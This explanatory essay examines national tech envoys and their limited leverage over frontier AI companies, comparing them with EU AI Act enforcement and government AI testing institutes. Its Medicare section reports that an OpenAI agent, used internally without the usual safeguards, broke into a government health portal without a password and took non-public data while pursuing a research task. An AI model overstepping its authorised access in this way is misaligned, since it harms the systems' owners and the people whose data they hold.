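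According to Renaissance Numérique, France started a network of European digital ambassadors, who meet formally twice a year and talk informally every two months. A core of six or seven countries coordinates every week. Denmark moved its ambassador to Copenhagen in 2023 largely to work more closely with these partners, and the ambassador's office said at the time that it looked forward to cooperating with the new EU office in California.

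The EU also has a separate network for cyber ambassadors. At a book launch recorded in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* (2024), Kurbalija argued that the two networks would soon have to merge because their subjects were closely linked. AI supports his argument, since a model that can find weaknesses in software concerns both groups.

### Envoys in consulates and a president's office

The United Kingdom appointed Joe White, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, as its technology envoy to the United States. He served until 2024 and concentrated on innovation and partnerships between the two countries. The envoy is also consul general in San Francisco, so the post comes with a staff and an established place among local diplomats, but with the ordinary duties of a consulate too. The government promised more such envoys in its 2023 strategy and named AI, quantum technology, engineering biology,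 semiconductors and telecoms as priorities.

Austria's post has a commercial structure. The foreign ministry runs Open Austria, its San Francisco office, together with the foreign trade arm of the chamber of commerce and the national investment agency. The consul, who holds the title of tech envoy, directs the office jointly with the trade commissioner. Bjola and Kornprobst describe the post as business-minded, but this leaves out part of its work. Gruver (2022), in *Tech Diplomacy*, credits Austria with starting two forums in Silicon Valley, one where diplomats compare methods and another where members of the Freedom Online Coalition talk to companies about human rights. Rauchbauer, the co-author of the Bay Area study, had been Austria's envoy, so he knew the work firsthand but was hardly a neutral judge of its value.

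Brazil made its deputy consul general in San Francisco, Eugenio Garcia, its tech envoy. Garcia is also one of the field's theorists, and Bjola and Kornprobst start from his definition of tech diplomacy. Brazil's embassies and consulates have 55 science and technology sections, which mainly aim to promote scientific and commercial cooperation. Garcia told a conference held during the UN General Assembly that tech diplomats from poorer countries come from "a different reality", where the digital revolution has left many citizens out (Cheney, 2022, *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy*). European envoys raise this concern less often.

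The decisive action in Brazil's 2024 dispute with Elon Musk's social network X, however, took place in Brasília. The Supreme Court suspended X nationwide, and the company eventually complied with the court's demands. A large country with its own courts and more than 200 million people can put pressure on a company from its capital. An envoy in California may help prevent or end such a conflict, but adds little to that pressure.

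Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology since 2024, works in the office of the president instead of the foreign ministry. This should make it easier to get a quick decision from several ministries, which French ambassadors have found difficult. The arrangement also ties the post to one president, whose successor could drop it without reorganising anything. Senegal was considering a digital ambassador in 2022, with advice from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy consultancy founded by the former British prime minister.

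### What companies want from an envoy

Ittelson and Rauchbauer interviewed 37 tech diplomats and their counterparts at companies. The companies' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whom to talk to. Switzerland, for instance, has a digital ambassador in Bern, a consul general in San Francisco who is also called tech ambassador, and an embassy in Washington that handles regulation. A company with a question about a draft law may not know which of them can answer it. Companies said Denmark succeeded partly because it had one recognisable person as the point of contact.

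They also said that some local envoys had little influence on policy in their capitals, and some seemed to be there to advertise their government's position. An envoy based in San Francisco can easily meet people in the industry but may lose touch with the ministers who make policy, while an envoy in the capital has the opposite problem. Denmark tries to avoid both problems by keeping the ambassador in Copenhagen and a permanent team in California. By July 2025 it had twelve people in Copenhagen and technical advisers in several embassies, according to Renaissance Numérique. Few small countries could afford that. Companies' preferences are also an imperfect guide for governments, since the envoy they find easiest to deal with may be the least demanding.

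### Posts that have fallen vacant

Several envoys had left their posts by July 2025. Renaissance Numérique listed no successor to White in San Francisco; to Nele Leosk, Estonia's ambassador for digital affairs until 2024; or to Tadej Rupel, whose Slovenian post combined digitalisation, AI and cyber security until January 2025. Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, also left in 2025. The list is partial, and a missing name does not prove that a government abolished or merged the post.

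The vacancies show how much these posts depend on having ministers who want them. No company will complain if a government leaves its tech envoy post vacant, whereas an embassy in Paris stays open after its ambassador leaves because France expects a replacement.

### The Cyber and Tech Retreat

Denmark and Australia have jointly chaired the Cyber and Tech Retreat since 2019. Once a year, cyber and tech envoys meet privately with companies and academics in the San Francisco area. They also hold online meetings, some planned and some called at short notice when something unexpected happens. In 2022 the envoys formalised their group as a network of more than 20 countries, according to Denmark's Tech Ambassador.

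According to Gruver, the envoys committed to improving their understanding of how technology affects societies and the balance of power, coordinating so that they could speak with a common voice, and engaging constructively with companies. None of these commitments binds a government to a particular policy, which makes it easier for countries with different laws to take part.

Smaller countries gain access they would struggle to get alone. When the Danes first approached companies in California, the companies often sent them back to the Danish branches. A foreign ministry receives diplomats partly because it wants its own diplomats received in return, but a company has no such motive. Gruver reports that meetings became easier to arrange as more countries sent envoys and companies learned what they were for. The Retreat extends this effect to governments without an office in California. A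 company can send one senior person to meet twenty governments in an afternoon, and a complaint several of them share is harder to dismiss as peculiar to one country. Officials can also compare what a company has told each of them.

There is little public evidence of results. Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists the meetings and the network as achievements but names no company that changed a policy because of them. Confidentiality may partly explain this, since people speak more openly in closed meetings. But it also lets companies appear cooperative without committing to anything in public.

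Poorer countries have the most to gain and are the least represented in the Bay Area. Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted 43 tech diplomacy outposts there from Europe and 14 from Asia and the Pacific, but few from low- and middle-income countries. Digital Watch reported that Kurbalija advised small states to choose a few priorities and skip the expensive office in Silicon Valley. African governments have begun to work together regionally, which spreads the cost. A few days a year at the Retreat would suit that approach well, provided Denmark and Australia invite countries beyond their usual partners.

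## What tech envoys can and cannot do about AI companies

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark made AI a priority for the Danish office in May 2024 with its second strategy for tech diplomacy, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024). The office was to talk to the leading AI companies and promote Danish priorities in international organisations to build agreement on norms, rules and standards. The ministry wanted this work to address the short-term and long-term "systemic risks" of AI. It also promised to recruit an AI specialist who understood the technology in depth and could explain what it meant for foreign and security policy.

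The plan is vaguer than the numbered targets of 2021–2023. Its AI chapter names no company, sets no deadline and does not define a systemic risk. A chatbot that spreads false election information and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could both qualify, but a diplomat would need to talk to different people about each. The most concrete promise was the specialist, who would be useful because a generalist can't easily judge whether a company's safety claims are sound. The ministry recently advertised for a tech adviser in California whose duties include AI, but it is unclear whether it ever filled the specialist's post.

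Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, from July to December 2025. The strategy had linked the presidency mainly to making Europe's technology industry more competitive. During that time, the EU's first duties for general-purpose AI models took effect, and the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the EU's AI law. The presidency gave Denmark influence over the agenda, but ministers and diplomats in Brussels do most of the presidency's work, and the tech ambassador's share in it is unclear. Denmark's foreign ministry describes no AI case in its current account of the tech ambassador's office.

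### Who makes the rules for AI

A week after Denmark published the strategy, Kurbalija told Euronews Next that the country cannot negotiate AI rules with companies because that is the EU's job. He made an exception for cyber security, where he said the Lisbon Treaty, the basis of the EU's constitution, lets member states make their own laws.

He is largely right about AI models. The EU's AI Act applies in all member states, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, so Denmark can't offer OpenAI lighter rules in return for a favour or threaten it with stricter ones. The exception is less clear-cut than he suggested. The treaty leaves national security to the member states, but the EU has passed several laws on cyber security. If a Danish envoy asks an AI company to help protect the Danish power grid from hackers, EU law may still cover part of the request.

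Defenders of the post can reply that an envoy can be useful without negotiating rules. Denmark votes on EU laws and has a seat on the board of national representatives that advises the Commission on the AI Act, so its officials need to know what the companies are building and whom to ask about it. Joe White, then the British envoy in San Francisco, said in the Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022) that "funnelling some of that information back" into government was as important as presenting British policy abroad.

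The reply answers Kurbalija's objection in principle, but it holds in practice only if a company tells a diplomat something it has not already published or told the Commission, and someone in the diplomat's home country acts on that information.

### Four ways to influence an AI company

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models. An envoy might influence one by warning the envoy's own government early, making a request of the company, joining other states in a common position, or giving evidence to legislators. Papers that the Australian government released under its freedom of information law give a rare view of contacts between a government and these companies. Most of the contacts they describe were with ministers or domestic departments.

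OpenAI gave the Australian government an early warning in August 2025, when it emailed an official in confidence that it would announce an Australian office on 26 August. The email, released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), mentions that the company had met "Ambassador Rudd" the week before. Kevin Rudd was Australia's ambassador in Washington, so a conventional diplomat was doing work for which Denmark had created a separate post. The warning was also easy for OpenAI to give, because both sides wanted to publicise the investment.

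Warnings about risk are harder to get in full. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Australian government during a visit in 2026 that AI was moving faster than the company would like. Anthropic then briefed operators of energy, water, telecoms and other essential services on how attackers could use advanced models. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat but didn't discuss Mythos*, the company left out its new model, Mythos. Briefing the operators directly was quicker than going through a foreign ministry, but it let Anthropic choose what to tell them.

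Australia also obtained a memorandum of understanding from Anthropic. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released a brief showing that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, met the company in the United States in August 2025 and Amodei at a summit in India the following February. Ministers' offices and the industry department negotiated the text, and it is unclear whether Australia's cyber ambassador helped. Amodei met the prime minister and other ministers on 1 April 2026, and the first aim in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) brief for the meeting was to encourage Anthropic's investment in Australia. Critics of the Danish post disliked the same mixture of commercial and political aims.

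Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in the Shepparton News that the memorandum is not legally binding. He added that Australia also needed Google's and OpenAI's models to be safe. His second point soon gained support when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that June.

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which followed Verdier's working group on AI governance, produced a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty countries signed it, but the United States, home to most frontier AI companies, did not, and the statement placed no legal duty on any company. The yearly Cyber and Tech Retreat is better suited to putting pressure on companies directly. The Danish ministry now says that more than 30 countries attend. If they all asked OpenAI for a named emergency contact, the company would find it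 awkward to refuse, though outsiders can't tell whether anyone has asked.

Legislators can often get evidence without an envoy's help. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). An envoy could still suggest questions for such a hearing or explain how other places regulate AI. At the 2024 book launch covered by Digital Watch, Ittelson said that California's focus on models instead of risks could influence rules elsewhere. A diplomat in San Francisco can follow California's bills more closely than a committee clerk in Canberra or Copenhagen.

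### Powers to compel and inspect

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that no envoy has. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk.

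The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so it has had only four months to use these powers. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

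The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test developers' models, sometimes before release. Their staff can try to make a model break into a practice network or give instructions for a weapon, whereas an envoy has only the company's word that a model is safe. But government AI institutes, like envoys, usually need the company's consent. An American executive order asks developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for cyber security tests, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), an Australian legislator's summary of a press article.

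| Instrument | Information from the company | Inspection of a model | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech envoy | On request | No | None |
| AI institute working by agreement | What the agreement covers | Yes, if the developer gives access | Usually none |
| European Commission under the AI Act | On legal demand | Yes | Fines |

A Danish authority that suspects a model is dangerous should therefore take its evidence to the Commission. The tech office can help the authority find the right people at the company and describe the problem in terms they will understand, but the office can't examine the model or force the company to change it.

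### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

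| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
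| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement makes news |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had better contacts in Canberra than the public inbox, since it had written to a government official a year earlier to announce its new office in advance. OpenAI's security team seems to have treated the notice as a routine bug report, although the company's own agent had exploited the flaw to enter a government system.

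The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post drawing on The Guardian's reporting, adds that Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September while acting as prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew by then, but OpenAI's security team had known for weeks. A tech envoy would struggle to arrange a meeting at that level, and even this one did not give Australia the information it needed.

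The government also lost time. OpenAI offered a briefing in its email, but the agency took 12 days to contact the company. An envoy who knew the right person at OpenAI could have saved several of those days if the agency had called the envoy.

Jessica Hunter has been Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology since the foreign minister appointed her in October 2025. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025) called AI a foreign policy priority, so the breach fell within Hunter's field. It is unclear whether she had any part in the response. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the agencies that ran the government's later review, and the foreign ministry is not among them. But the list covers only the review, and Hunter may have spoken privately to OpenAI or other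 governments.

Prime Minister Albanese handled the public complaint himself. He announced an investigation while at the UN General Assembly in New York (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). He told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure and described the breach in a UN speech (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI apologised within days (OpenAI, 2026, *How we will do better for Australia*). It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). An ambassador's private complaint would probably have achieved less, because much of the pressure came from the publicity.

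In November the government turned to legislation. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report cyber incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including one suggesting a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

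None of these plans binds a company yet. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory system with deadlines, and it creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Marles said the review showed that Australia already had very good cyber protections, but the government has not published the full report, so outsiders can't check his claim.

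The EU's reporting duty might not have covered the breach either. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. It is also debatable whether the duty applies to a model that a company uses only internally. To be sure of hearing about a similar case, Australia would need a reporting law that covers unauthorised access even when it causes little harm.

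### Access to restricted models

Governments also want access to models that companies do not release to everyone. By early June 2026, Australia had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to Chaney's summary. Anthropic said its new partners included organisations in energy, water, health care and communications, as well as suppliers of widely used software.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had made Fable 5 public only two days earlier, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An agreement with Anthropic is little help against such an order, because the American government makes the decision. An ally that wants an exemption has to persuade American officials,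 which is the job of its embassy in Washington. A tech envoy could tell the embassy which users would suffer most from losing access and what the company was asking for. It is unclear whether any envoy did this in June.

Australia's Department of Home Affairs has played down the need for such access. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told government bodies they can stay protected without the most advanced models and should first fix neglected security basics. This is sensible advice for an agency with lapses such as checking its security inbox only once a day. Still, in October several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Agencies without access to the best models will depend on others to find such flaws before attackers do.

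### How AI companies conduct their own diplomacy

AI companies now approach governments themselves rather than waiting for envoys to contact them. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to offer governments partnerships on data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. Later that year it hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to lead the programme. It also published an economic plan, written with the consultancy Mandala Partners, for how Australia could benefit from AI. On the day Australia revealed the Medicare breach, AI developers told the UN Security Council that advanced models needed safeguards.

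Kurbalija predicts which governments a company will court by looking at how it makes its money and in which countries. This helps explain why Google and Meta have a strong presence in Brussels and why Microsoft takes part in cyber security negotiations. By the same reasoning, frontier AI companies should favour countries with many potential customers, or with land and electricity for data centres. In its email to Canberra, OpenAI named India and Brazil as its other priority countries for investment.

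AI companies bring their own proposals to the countries they favour. Ministers there can raise safety at the same meetings if they are willing to risk losing some of the investment. Denmark can expect fewer such visits, so it has more reason to keep a team in California that can ask for meetings.
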